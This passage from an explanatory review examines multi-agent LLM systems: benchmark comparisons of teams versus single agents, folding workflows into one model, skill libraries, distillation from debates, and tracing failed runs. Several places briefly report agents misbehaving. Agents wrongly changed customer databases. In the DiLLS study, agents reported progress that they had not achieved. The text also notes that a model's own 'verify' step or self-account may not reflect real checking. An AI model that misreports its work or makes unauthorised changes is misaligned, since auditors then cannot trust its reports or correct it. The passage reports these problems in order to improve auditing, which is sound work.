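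Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five percentage points. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also favours teams. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash counts as a gain on Terminal-Bench because one team scored 20% and the single agent scored 15%, although two other teams scored 5%. When the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams, the rule predicts 13 of 16 results correctly. All seven combinations at or above 45% did worse with teams, as the rule predicts, but only six of the nine below 45% did better.

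*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) showed mathematically that chance also biases such a check in the rule's favour. If a single agent scores below its true ability by chance, the low score puts it on the side of the threshold where the rule predicts a gain and also makes the team's gain look larger. If λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real ability, and β is the true slope of the gain against ability, the measured slope tends towards λβ − (1 − λ). With λ at 0.8 and no true relationship (β = 0), the measured slope would still be −0.2.

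The averages on WorkBench do not fit the rule either. Single agents scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, but decentralized teams still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralized team for tasks like these, with many tools and a single-agent score of 63%. So the full equation can favour a team where the threshold alone would rule one out.

### How far the equation can be trusted

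Kim and colleagues report that their equation identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had left out when fitting it, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a prediction from model capability alone. This would make the equation useful to a developer whose task is much like those in the study. The 87% is weaker evidence for new kinds of tasks, because the left-out configurations came from benchmarks that the researchers had also used to fit the equation. When they left out an entire benchmark, the equation predicted success rates on it poorly.

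The equation also explains a limited share of the differences in performance. Its cross-validated R², the share of variation it accounts for in data it was not fitted to, is 0.373, down from 0.513 in the earlier version with 180 configurations. A simpler equation with only capability, tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the 16 further parameters for coordination and its interactions add only 0.013. By AIC, a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, the full equation is slightly worse than the simple one.

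This is partly because overhead, message density, overlap between agents, efficiency and error amplification had no direct effects distinguishable from zero. Coordination may still hurt performance. Kim and colleagues measured each of these once per arrangement and used the same value on every benchmark, so the data contain only five different values of overhead, and the regression can hardly separate overhead from everything else that differs between, say, a centralized and a hybrid team. The table of results is better evidence than the coefficients that arrangements matter.

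An interaction between efficiency and the number of tools seemed to matter, which Kim and colleagues read as a sign that coordination is especially burdensome when agents have many tools. It was a headline finding in the earlier version, with a coefficient of −0.330. With six benchmarks, the coefficient shrank to −0.096, and it too lost significance after the correction for having so few benchmarks.

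The models in the main experiment went up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. For all three, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, scoring 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team was best each time. A developer who followed the equation for GPT-5.2 would have chosen a hybrid team and scored 39%, below the single agent's 45%.

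The simple threshold did better on the same models. GPT-5.2 alone scored 45%, right at the threshold, and its best teams gained only three points. The two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams gained 14 points each.

### Tests with a customer in the conversation

Yang and Shi tested the threshold in customer service, a setting the original study did not include. They published their plan before running the main experiment. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and either a single agent or a centralized team answered. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent with sole access to the database, and an adviser on company policy. The experiment covered about 7,950 conversations. The team could use roughly four times as many output tokens as the single agent used in a typical longer conversation.

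In ten combinations of model and company, the single agent scored clearly above 45%, and the team did worse in all ten, as the rule predicts. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the rule predicts a gain, but the team did worse there too. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7% with a single agent to 19.3% with the team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. Without a token limit, the Gemini team caught up with the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the GPT-5 nano team still scored ten points lower than the single agent. In this experiment, always using a single agent would have been a better rule than the threshold.

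But the team had a serious design flaw: its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools that the database agent used. Only 25% of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, and the database agent refused or redirected 41%. The researchers had required 90% to go through as written for the test to count as valid. They reported the failure and did not rerun the experiment, so the results are stronger evidence about this team than about centralized teams in general.

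On three of the combinations, Yang and Shi also gave a single agent the team's cycle of planning and reviewing, with the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the telecom tasks, this agent scored 36.0%, against 34.0% for the ordinary single agent and 12.0% for the team. The extra planning did no harm within a single context, so the team's lower score came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool definitions from the planning agent.

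The same division creates work for an auditor. Although it is clear which agent is meant to decide and which is meant to act, the database often received something different from what the orchestrator ordered, so an auditor would have to compare every order with the call that followed. The researchers could do this because they logged both. A single agent has no such gap between order and action. The extra agents also did not make the system noticeably safer. Multi-agent systems wrongly changed the database in 43 of 1,950 conversations and single agents did so in 55, a difference that could easily be chance.

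### Other tasks and larger teams

Other studies from 2026 also found that the benefit depends on the model and the task, but they differ on how. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated space, adding a second agent helped most models when the agents could work in parallel. Weak and mid-level models gained most, which fits the idea that a low single-agent score leaves more room for improvement. CooperBench, a Stanford experiment on coding, found the opposite. Its first author, Hao Zhu, is quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* as saying that one model does better than two agents sharing the work, which matches Cognition's early warnings about several agents writing code.

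Researchers also disagree about which role in a team most needs a strong model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can beat a much larger single agent on tasks that need many tools, and that the orchestrator's ability matters more than the subagents'. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored slightly higher than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, for example 42% against 37% with two Claude models. The differences were only two to five points on 100 tasks, so the two studies may not conflict.

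*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) studied much larger teams. Teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software engineering, which argued that adding people to a project can slow it down. Teams of every size used the same instructions and the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Turbo. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents (six for a ticket-booking system), then rose.

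This doesn't make eight the best team size. Total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so the smallest team was the cheapest. The minimum appears because Wu and colleagues divide the total by the number of agents. Suppose a project needs F tokens of shared work however many agents there are, plus a tokens for each agent and b × n² tokens for communication among n agents. The cost per agent is then

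F/n + a + b × n

which falls and then rises, with its minimum at √(F/b). Such a curve would appear even if the extra agents contributed nothing to the finished application. Wu and colleagues did not report how good the applications were at each team size, which is what a developer would need to know to decide whether the extra tokens were worth it.

The researchers did measure quality for a team of their own design, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits direct messages between them. On five web applications, the team implemented 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework in which agents play fixed roles such as product manager and engineer, but it used four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison, the team implemented 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, implemented 82.0%. Both used about the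 same number of tokens, but the team took 34% longer. With only five applications, a gap of under four points is too small to show that the team was better.

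## One model playing every role

In many multi-agent systems, every agent runs on the same model, and the agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and when they act. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could play all the roles in turn in a single long conversation. On six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering, this setup scored about as well as the team of agents, and the researchers estimated that it cost less.

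The OneFlow system first searches for a good workflow (a program that sets which agent acts when) and then has one agent run it. Other researchers have reduced teams to one agent by giving it a library of skills or training it on a team's transcripts.

### From three agents to one conversation

Suppose a team consists of a planner, a coder and a tester. One model can take over all three roles like this:

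1. The software opens a conversation with the task and some general instructions.
2. It adds the planner's instructions as a new message, and the model writes a plan.
3. It adds the coder's instructions below the plan. The same model writes the code, with everything so far in view.
4. It adds the tester's instructions. The model asks for a test run, and the software runs the tests and adds the results.
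5. If a test failed, the software adds the coder's instructions again. Otherwise it stops.

The model doesn't choose whose turn it is. The team's original routing code still does that.

One model can play every role because a language model's next message depends only on the text it receives and on chance. If the single conversation gives the same model the same instructions and history that an agent would receive, the next message has the same probability distribution. The history after that step therefore has the same distribution too, and so on to the end of the run. Xu and colleagues set three conditions: tools must behave the same way given the same input, routing must depend only on the visible history and the tool results, and the model must either choose its words deterministically or use the same random numbers in both versions.

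The proof assumes that every agent in the original team sees the whole history, but many agents see only part of it. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a real team will perform the same once folded. In the folded version, for example, the coder also sees the planner's instructions and everything the planner wrote, whereas the team might have passed on only the plan. In a test with Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model, folding one workflow raised the input from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per task.

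### Reusing stored computation

When a model processes a token, its attention layers compute two sets of numbers for it, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The KV cache stores these numbers so the model doesn't have to recompute them. They depend on all the text before the token, so the software can reuse them only if that text is identical. Two agents whose prompts begin with different instructions can't share a cache, even if the same documents follow. OneFlow adds each role's instructions at the end of the conversation, so the earlier text stays the same and its cache can be reused.

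Suppose the task is 1,000 tokens long, the plan 500 and the code 1,000, not counting instructions. With separate agents, the planner processes 1,000 tokens, the coder 1,500 and the tester 2,500, for a total of 5,000. A single conversation processes each piece once, for a total of 2,500. In general, separate agents process the full text at every step, while a single agent processes only what is new. Generating the text takes the same computation either way.

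### Accuracy and cost

Xu and colleagues folded workflows from both OneFlow and AFlow, an earlier program that also designs workflows automatically. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table gives scores in percent, with the average and total cost calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, folded | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
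| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Average | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Cost of all six | $6.28 | $4.09 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

A single call that asks the model to reason step by step averages 75.3, so AFlow's teams gained 3.6 points over it, and the folded versions kept about two-thirds of that gain. OneFlow's workflows scored no lower when folded, perhaps because its search favours workflows with few agents. On HotpotQA, the team and the folded version have identical scores, token counts and costs, so the "team" was probably already a single agent.

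Most of the saving comes from the simpler workflows. Replacing AFlow's teams with OneFlow's cuts the cost by 66%, and having one model play every role in OneFlow's teams cuts the remaining cost by 20%. These figures include the cost of running the workflows but exclude the cost of searching for them.

The saving from folding is also an estimate. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers, where the researchers could not control the cache, so they calculated what an ideal cache would have saved. They measured speed directly on Qwen-3 8B and found no clear gain. The folded AFlow workflow took 53.5 seconds per task on average, against 55.0 for the team. The folded OneFlow workflow took 4.8 seconds, against 4.3 for the team, and completed 31% fewer tasks per second. Accuracy held up, and AFlow's score on HumanEval rose from 86.8% to 90.5%, a difference of about five of the 131 problems.

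The researchers also tested the folded workflows on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 180 trip-planning tasks that require tools. The workflows again matched the teams' success rate at a lower estimated cost. But most of the tasks were small. AFlow's workflow for MATH, the longest of the six, used about 16,000 tokens per question, far less than the 200,000-token context windows that Anthropic's research agents can fill.

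### How OneFlow searches

OneFlow starts with a single model call that answers the question directly, and tests it on a fifth of the benchmark. It then runs 20 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of candidate workflows and explores the promising branches more often. In each round it picks one of four workflows: the original call or one of the three best so far. One model, the designer, reads the workflow's code and a log of its mistakes, then proposes a small change, such as adding a reviewer. A second model, the critic, revises the proposal to make it cheaper to run. OneFlow then tests the result and adds it to the tree.

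It ranks workflows by α × P − β × C, where P is performance, C is cost, and α and β set how much each matters. The critic is the main addition to AFlow's method. Xu and colleagues found that the designer alone produced workflows that performed very well but were expensive to run.

Both models have to explain their changes in signed comments in the code. An auditor can look up why a workflow has two testers, for example, but the explanation is a model's own account of what it was trying to do.

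### Teams that don't fold

A team of different models can't become one conversation with one model. GPT-4o mini can follow the instructions written for a Claude agent, but it won't produce Claude's answers, and neither model can use the other's cache. Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design one set of mixed teams from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These teams averaged 79.5% on the six benchmarks and cost $6.40. They scored almost the same as the folded OneFlow workflows but cost nearly four times as much. The researchers call this a pilot and expect well-designed mixed teams to do better.

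A second model can be valuable as a reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models.

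Some teams with only one model also can't be folded faithfully into a single conversation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) excludes teams whose agents hold private information, argue opposing sides or need to work independently. Majority voting, for example, depends on independent answers. If one conversation produces five answers in a row, the later ones can copy the earlier ones, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic's research subagents would lose their parallel search and separate context windows if folded into one conversation.

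### Skills in place of agents

Li replaces each agent with a skill, which consists of a short description, instructions and, if needed, a tool. Anthropic introduced skills of this kind in 2025. To convert a team, a developer breaks each agent's role into separate abilities, decides which of them need a tool, and writes the handover rules into the instructions. For example, the planner's instructions might require the plan to list the functions the coder needs.

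In Li's tests, GPT-4o mini performed all the roles in one call, writing a labelled section for each. The original teams had made three or four calls.

| Benchmark | Team's score | Single agent's score | Team's tokens | Single agent's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| HumanEval | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| HotpotQA | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half as long. The HumanEval result is weak evidence about quality, because Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it solved the problem.

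In these tests the agent had three or four skills and used them in a set order. An agent that replaces many specialists would have to choose from a long list of skills. Li tested this separately with invented libraries of 5 to 200 skills, asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to name the right one for each task. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and was about 20% at 200.

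Li fits the decline with the formula

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has halved and γ sets how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o mini, κ is 92 and γ is 1.72. Li describes a sharp drop past a threshold, but the curve is fairly gradual, at about 85% for 30 skills and 72% for 50. A developer who treated κ as a safe limit would get the wrong skill half the time.

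Most selection errors come from similar skills. When all 20 skills in a library were clearly distinct, both models always chose the right one. When Li added a similar one for each skill, such as "compute the average" beside "calculate the sum", accuracy fell by 7 to 30 points. With 60 or more skills, sorting them into groups and having the model choose a group first raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Newer models may be able to choose accurately from longer lists.

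### Training one model on a team's debates

A developer can also train a model to reason as a team would. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, had five copies of a model debate each question for up to three rounds. They kept reasoning that led to correct answers, about 2 million examples in all, and used it to train single models, called students, in three ways:

- **Imitation.** The student learns to reproduce the debaters' reasoning.
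- **Varied solutions.** Another model picks up to three correct solutions that take different approaches, and the student learns them all.
- **Step rewards.** A separate reward model learns to score each step by how well it fits the debate's consensus. The student then writes several solutions to a question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The table shows scores on GSM8K after training on GSM8K debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any of the students.

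| Student | Before training | Imitation | Varied solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |

Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 4.8% across their experiments, slightly short of the debating team. Step rewards were the only method that helped all five students here, but they also required the most compute, about 20 hours on eight H100 chips for an 8B student, compared with six hours on one chip for imitation.

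These gains don't show how much the debate contributed, because the students were also learning from a larger model. Training Qwen3-8B on debates between copies of itself is a better test. In that test, step rewards raised its GSM8K score from 88.2% to 88.4%, and the other two methods lowered it. Luo and colleagues report that training on answers the agents had produced independently also helped. Much of what the students learned may therefore have come from seeing more good solutions, whether or not the agents had debated them.

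*Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) covers tool use, which AgentArk does not, in a system that recommends products. Its single model, trained on the transcripts of a tool-using team, outperformed that team by 8.7% to 39.5%. A model that only imitated the team would be unlikely to outperform it, which suggests that the training added something beyond imitation.

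### What happens to the record

Xu and colleagues, Li, and Luo and colleagues measured accuracy and cost. None of them asked people to find a fault in the records their systems left, so the effects on auditing are mostly inferred from the designs.

Combining the agents into one model leaves one continuous transcript, with no handover like the one that lost the asset manager's table. Xu and colleagues suggest summarizing older parts of the conversation when it grows too long, but this could lose details again. OneFlow records which role produced each message, so an investigator can still see which instructions the model had just received.

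Ruling out causes is harder when one model plays every role, though. If a separate tester approves bad code, the investigator can read exactly what the tester received and rule out everything else. A model that has already planned and written the code comes to testing having seen the plan, the coder's reasoning and both earlier sets of instructions, any of which might have influenced its decision. The software can still block it from using a tool during testing, but can't stop what it has already read from influencing it.

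Researchers have measured whether a reviewer does worse when it has seen the work being produced, though not in folded workflows. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, reported that a model found errors better in a fresh session than in the one where it had written the work. Song later excluded one same-session run because its results may not have been raw model output. The gap then shrank to 28.6% for the fresh session against 27.1% for the same session and was no longer significant. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. The fresh reviewer also didn't see the user's request, so the comparison changed two things at once. Cognition's experience favours fresh reviewers, but its coding agents had worked for hours, while Song's examples were short.

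*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a much larger effect by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open-weight models not specifically trained for reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the correct answer when the error was in their own text. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from about 28% of its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

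Li's single agent resembles this setup because it writes the solution and checks it within one answer. OneFlow's tester has some protection because a new message tells it to test. A developer could also paste the code into that message so that the model reads it as someone else's work. The model would then have to process the code again. Neither Tsui nor Xu and colleagues tested this.

The record an agent leaves depends on how it uses skills. If it names a skill and the software then loads that skill's instructions, the log shows the choice, and an auditor can spot a wrong one. If the agent does everything in one answer, a "verify" heading doesn't prove that it checked anything.

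Training one model to play every role removes the most from the record, because the model exchanges no messages. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the transcript shows five agents each working out that a girl has 27 eggs. The trained model does the calculation once, then repeats the steps in another paragraph and calls the reasoning correct. An auditor can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether the model checked it.

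The text may still be easier to follow. When a language model graded the students' reasoning, the score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 before training to 4.07 after training with step rewards. This score measures how the reasoning reads, not whether it caused the answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for accuracy also begin to write as if several people were talking, so the text may show some of an internal division of labour. Unlike separate agents, these voices have no inputs of their own that an investigator could inspect or change. If developers keep the debates they used for training, an auditor could see what the model learned from, but not which debate, if any, led to a particular answer.

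## Following an error back through the record of a run

A multi-agent system that keeps its agents separate produces several histories, which may be stored in different programs or on different machines. Following an error from the final answer back to its source requires software that joins these histories into one trace.

### How software records a run

Before AI agents existed, engineers used tracing for web services in which one request sets off work in many separate programs. In an agent system, the tracing software gives the whole run an identifier and makes a timed entry, called a span, for each model call and tool call. Each span stores its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. A program can use these links to draw the run as a tree.

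For the asset manager's financial report, part of a trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The whole run |
| 2 | 1 | Agent B analyses the market data |
| 3 | 2 | B's model call, with 14,000 tokens of output |
| 4 | 1 | Agent C writes the report |
| 5 | 4 | C's model call, with about 8,000 tokens of input |

Every span would show a success, but anyone who compared spans 3 and 5 could see that C received much less than B wrote. They could not tell from the counts that the missing part contained the table of verified figures.

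The parent link has to carry over when work passes from one program to another. The sending program attaches a short string called `traceparent`, which contains the identifiers of the run and the current span. The receiving program records its own spans under them. If a program along the way drops the string, the later work looks like a separate run. Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In July 2026 the standard fixed the names of the fields that carry this information, so that traces can continue across tools from different developers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

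According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the company's toolkit for building agents records a subagent's model and tool calls under the tool call that started it, so one trace shows the whole chain of delegation. (The signed entries in Aegis lacked this chain.) In an August 2026 guide, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) instead recommended giving each subagent its own trace, linked to its parent's, so that the orchestrator's trace stays short and can serve as an index.

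Both layouts show which agent handed over a task, but not what it passed along with the task. AAIF therefore suggests also recording what the parent passed on (such as a summary or a file), whether the subagent inherited the parent's permissions, and whether the parent checked the result.

### A standard still in development

The open-source project OpenTelemetry defines common formats for traces and similar records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the spans of an agent run, such as `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. A span for an agent call must record the operation and the model's provider. It should also include the agent's name, identifier and version if the software has them, and preferably the token counts. Recording the messages themselves is optional.

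These conventions are still marked "Development", so names can change, and an auditor who compares old and new traces may find the same event under two names. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. That repository had no official release as of 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the software company TrueFoundry.

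Companies have started using the format anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform in October 2026. But spans appear only where someone has written code to produce them, and writing that code takes substantial engineering time for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to hand much of that work to a team of agents. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code and check the resulting records with a validation tool. Engineers review the plan and the code.

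A trace that follows the conventions can still leave out what an investigator needs most. Anthropic's toolkit does no tracing until the developer turns it on, and then it records durations, model names and tool names but not the text that agents read and write. Developers can add that text, though Anthropic advises against it unless they have approval to store such data. Even the fullest setting removes the model's extended thinking. By default, the trace identifies the account that the application uses, not the customer for whom the agent acted, so developers who need the customer's identity have to add it.

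Spans can also go missing. The software exports traces in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses the current batch if someone kills the process. A missing span therefore doesn't prove that the step never happened.

AAIF proposes a context receipt as a compromise between storing everything and storing only counts. The receipt lists which documents and tool descriptions reached the model, with their versions and the number of tokens they added, but not their text. A receipt for agent C would have shown that the table never arrived, without storing any of the firm's market data.

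### How AgentTrace looks for the source

A tree of spans shows which step started which. An error can also travel through data, for instance when one agent uses a number that another calculated much earlier. Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, presented a program that uses both kinds of connection to find the likely source of a failure. It works in four stages:

1. It turns the log into a graph. Each action is a point, and arrows run from an action to the same agent's next action, from sending a message to receiving it, and from producing data to using it.
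2. It starts at the action where the error became visible and follows the arrows backwards, for up to ten levels. Every action it reaches is a candidate.
3. It scores each candidate on five groups of features.
4. It ranks the candidates by score.

The score of an action v is

score(v) = 0.70 P + 0.20 S + 0.05 C + 0.03 F + 0.02 E

where each letter is the average of several features, scaled to run from 0 to 1. P is position, meaning how early the action comes and how far it lies from the visible error. S is structure, such as how many later actions depend on it. C is content, such as words like "error" or "maybe", or an unusual length. F is flow, which covers whether the work changed hands and how important the agent's role is. E is confidence, either a figure that the model stated or a count of hedging words. AgentTrace needs no language model for any of this.

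Suppose a user asks how much a company's sales grew from 2024 to 2025, and the planner requests sales figures for the wrong years. Each step depends only on the one before it. The table applies the features in Wang's appendix to this run and adds up the two largest groups.

| Step | What happens | P | S | 0.70 P + 0.20 S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reads the request | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
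| 2 | The planner asks for sales in 2023 and 2024 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.523 |
| 3 | The searcher finds those two figures | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.530 |
| 4 | The analyst calculates the growth | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.520 |
| 5 | The writer drafts the report | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.493 |
| 6 | A check rejects the report because it has no figure for 2025 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.400 |

Tracing back from step 6 leads to all five earlier steps, so it doesn't eliminate any of them as the source of the error. If the searcher had also saved a copy of a web page that no other agent used, the trace would have skipped that step.

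The position features don't separate the candidates either. Two of the four rise over the run and two fall, so they cancel out in a straight chain. The structure features put step 3 slightly ahead of step 2 because step 3 is nearer the middle of the chain. Together, these two groups rank the searcher as the most likely source of the error, although it did exactly what the plan told it to do. Its lead is only 0.007, and the remaining groups, with a combined weight of 0.10, could put the plan first.

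Wang reports that AgentTrace sometimes puts too much emphasis on early steps, but the formula in the paper doesn't explain this. The program may calculate position differently.

### What the 550 scenarios test

Wang tested AgentTrace on 550 artificial failures in ten domains, including software development, customer service, healthcare and financial trading. Each scenario began as a correct run, generated from a template, in which three to five agents took 8 to 15 actions. Wang then planted one fault, such as a reversed comparison or a shortened message, carried its effects through the later steps, and verified that removing the fault prevented the error.

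| Method | Correct step ranked first | Correct step in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| First step of the run | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Step just before the visible error | 12.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4 reading the whole trace | 68.5% | 81.4% |
| AgentTrace | 94.9% | 98.4% |

AgentTrace took an average of 0.12 seconds per run to look for the cause of an error, and GPT-4 took 8.3 seconds. In one scenario, a coding agent typed `=` where it needed `==`, a reviewer approved the code, and the tests failed two steps after the typo. AgentTrace identified the typo as the cause, but GPT-4 picked the failed test that resulted from it. Nearly half of GPT-4's 173 mistakes were of this kind. But Wang used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and a current model would probably do much better, so the 26-point gap is weak evidence of how AgentTrace compares with language models today.

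The bigger problem is that Wang's generator placed 60% of the faults at step 2 or 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6, and only 10% later. In all three example runs in the paper, the fault is at step 3. Wang chose the weights, including the 0.70 for position, by trying combinations on 50 further scenarios. If those scenarios came from the same generator, the search would have favored weights that fit any pattern in where the generator places faults.

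With position features alone, AgentTrace found the right step in 87.3% of scenarios. With structure and content features but no position, it found the right step in 45.6%, well below GPT-4. AgentTrace's advantage therefore depends mostly on where a step sits in the run and very little on what the step contains.

AgentTrace does more than guess an early step, though. It ranked the correct step first for 92.7% of the late faults, compared with 96.1% of the early ones. A rule that always named the same step number could be right at most 60% of the time, even if every early fault were at a single step. Position must therefore carry some other information. The templates may leave a regular distance between the fault and the visible error, which a program could use without detecting anything wrong. The published results don't show whether this happens. They are also inconsistent, because always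 choosing the first step was right 3.6% of the time, although Wang reports no faults before step 2.

Wang argues that position matters not only because of how the benchmark was built, but also because early planning decisions shape everything that follows. That is plausible for a team with an orchestrator, where a wrong assignment in step 2 can spoil every subagent's work, while a mistake in the last step can spoil only the output. This explains why early errors do more damage, but we can't infer from it how often the error behind a real failure comes early. In the financial report, the last agent introduced the invented figure.

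Wang has published the code and scenarios, so other researchers could spread the faults evenly, vary their distance from the visible error, and refit the weights. A harder test would use benchmarks of real failed runs, which are messier than Wang's scenarios, each of which has exactly one root cause.

### Why a dependency is not yet a cause

Wang defines the root cause as the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error, which is a claim about what would have happened in a different run. AgentTrace uses only the record of the actual run, and its arrows show that one action came before another or supplied something to it.

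In Wang's scenarios, 61% of the arrows merely connect an agent's consecutive actions. If an agent reads an irrelevant file and then writes a correct summary from memory, the graph still has an arrow from the file to the summary, even though replacing the file wouldn't change the summary. Even when an agent uses its input, correcting that input might not help. In the sales example, the searcher might have returned the 2023 and 2024 figures whatever the plan asked for, because the 2025 accounts weren't out yet. The log would look the same, but a corrected plan would still have led to a rejected report.

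Two errors can also contribute to the same failure. In one of Wang's research scenarios, an agent wrote a poor search query and then filtered the results too strictly, and both errors contributed. AgentTrace named the query as the root cause, which the benchmark counted as wrong because Wang had planted the fault in the filter. Wang attributes 12 of the 28 scenarios that AgentTrace got wrong to their having several plausible root causes.

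The graph can also omit an important arrow or point. AgentTrace finds data dependencies by tracking references to variables, so it could miss a number that one agent mentions in passing and another repeats in different words. If the asset manager's log records only the agents' actions, the graph goes straight from B to C and omits the software that lost the table, so ranking the graph's points cannot identify that software.

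The steps AgentTrace lists are therefore best treated as possible causes of the error. Testing one still means correcting that step and rerunning the rest, probably several times, but the ranking can save time by suggesting which step to correct first.

### Summaries for human readers

AgentTrace returns a ranked list of steps, but a developer also needs to understand what the agents were trying to do at those steps. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems for about 90 minutes each. One was a startup founder, two were product developers and five were PhD students.

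The developers described a similar routine. They first try to get an overview of the run, then search for behaviour that might explain the failure, then read around it to work out why it happened. All eight found the first stage mentally taxing, and some took notes or reconstructed the team's plan by hand. One developer often had to infer whether the agents had followed the plan, because the log didn't record whether they had. Another warned against studying one agent's behaviour in isolation, since a later action may make up for an earlier failure.

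In response, Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS, a tool for teams of agents with an orchestrator. Its top level, called activity, shows each plan the team made, which of the plan's actions succeeded or failed, and why the team changed plans. Selecting an action opens the next level, which lists the operations that agents carried out for it and summarizes each result. The lowest level shows the original log of each operation. Without opening any of the web pages the agents read, a developer can notice that the second plan repeats the first.

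Unlike AgentTrace, DiLLS relies on language models for its upper levels. It prompts the agents to assess their own progress and generates summaries of what they did. AAIF advises developers to build summaries from the trace rather than from the model's own account, which may be wrong. DiLLS reduces this risk by keeping the log accessible. One participant in its user study noticed that the agents had reported progress even though their new plan had achieved no more than the old one. This led her to open the details, and she concluded that the agents had judged their progress without considering everything they had found under earlier plans.

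For that study, Sheng and colleagues recruited 12 people who had built multi-agent systems, mostly in research. The researchers ran Magentic-One, a Microsoft system with an orchestrator and four specialist agents, on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They picked four cases from the wrong answers. One question asked what an acronym in a US government glossary stands for, with the clue that the acronym is also the name of a New Testament book.

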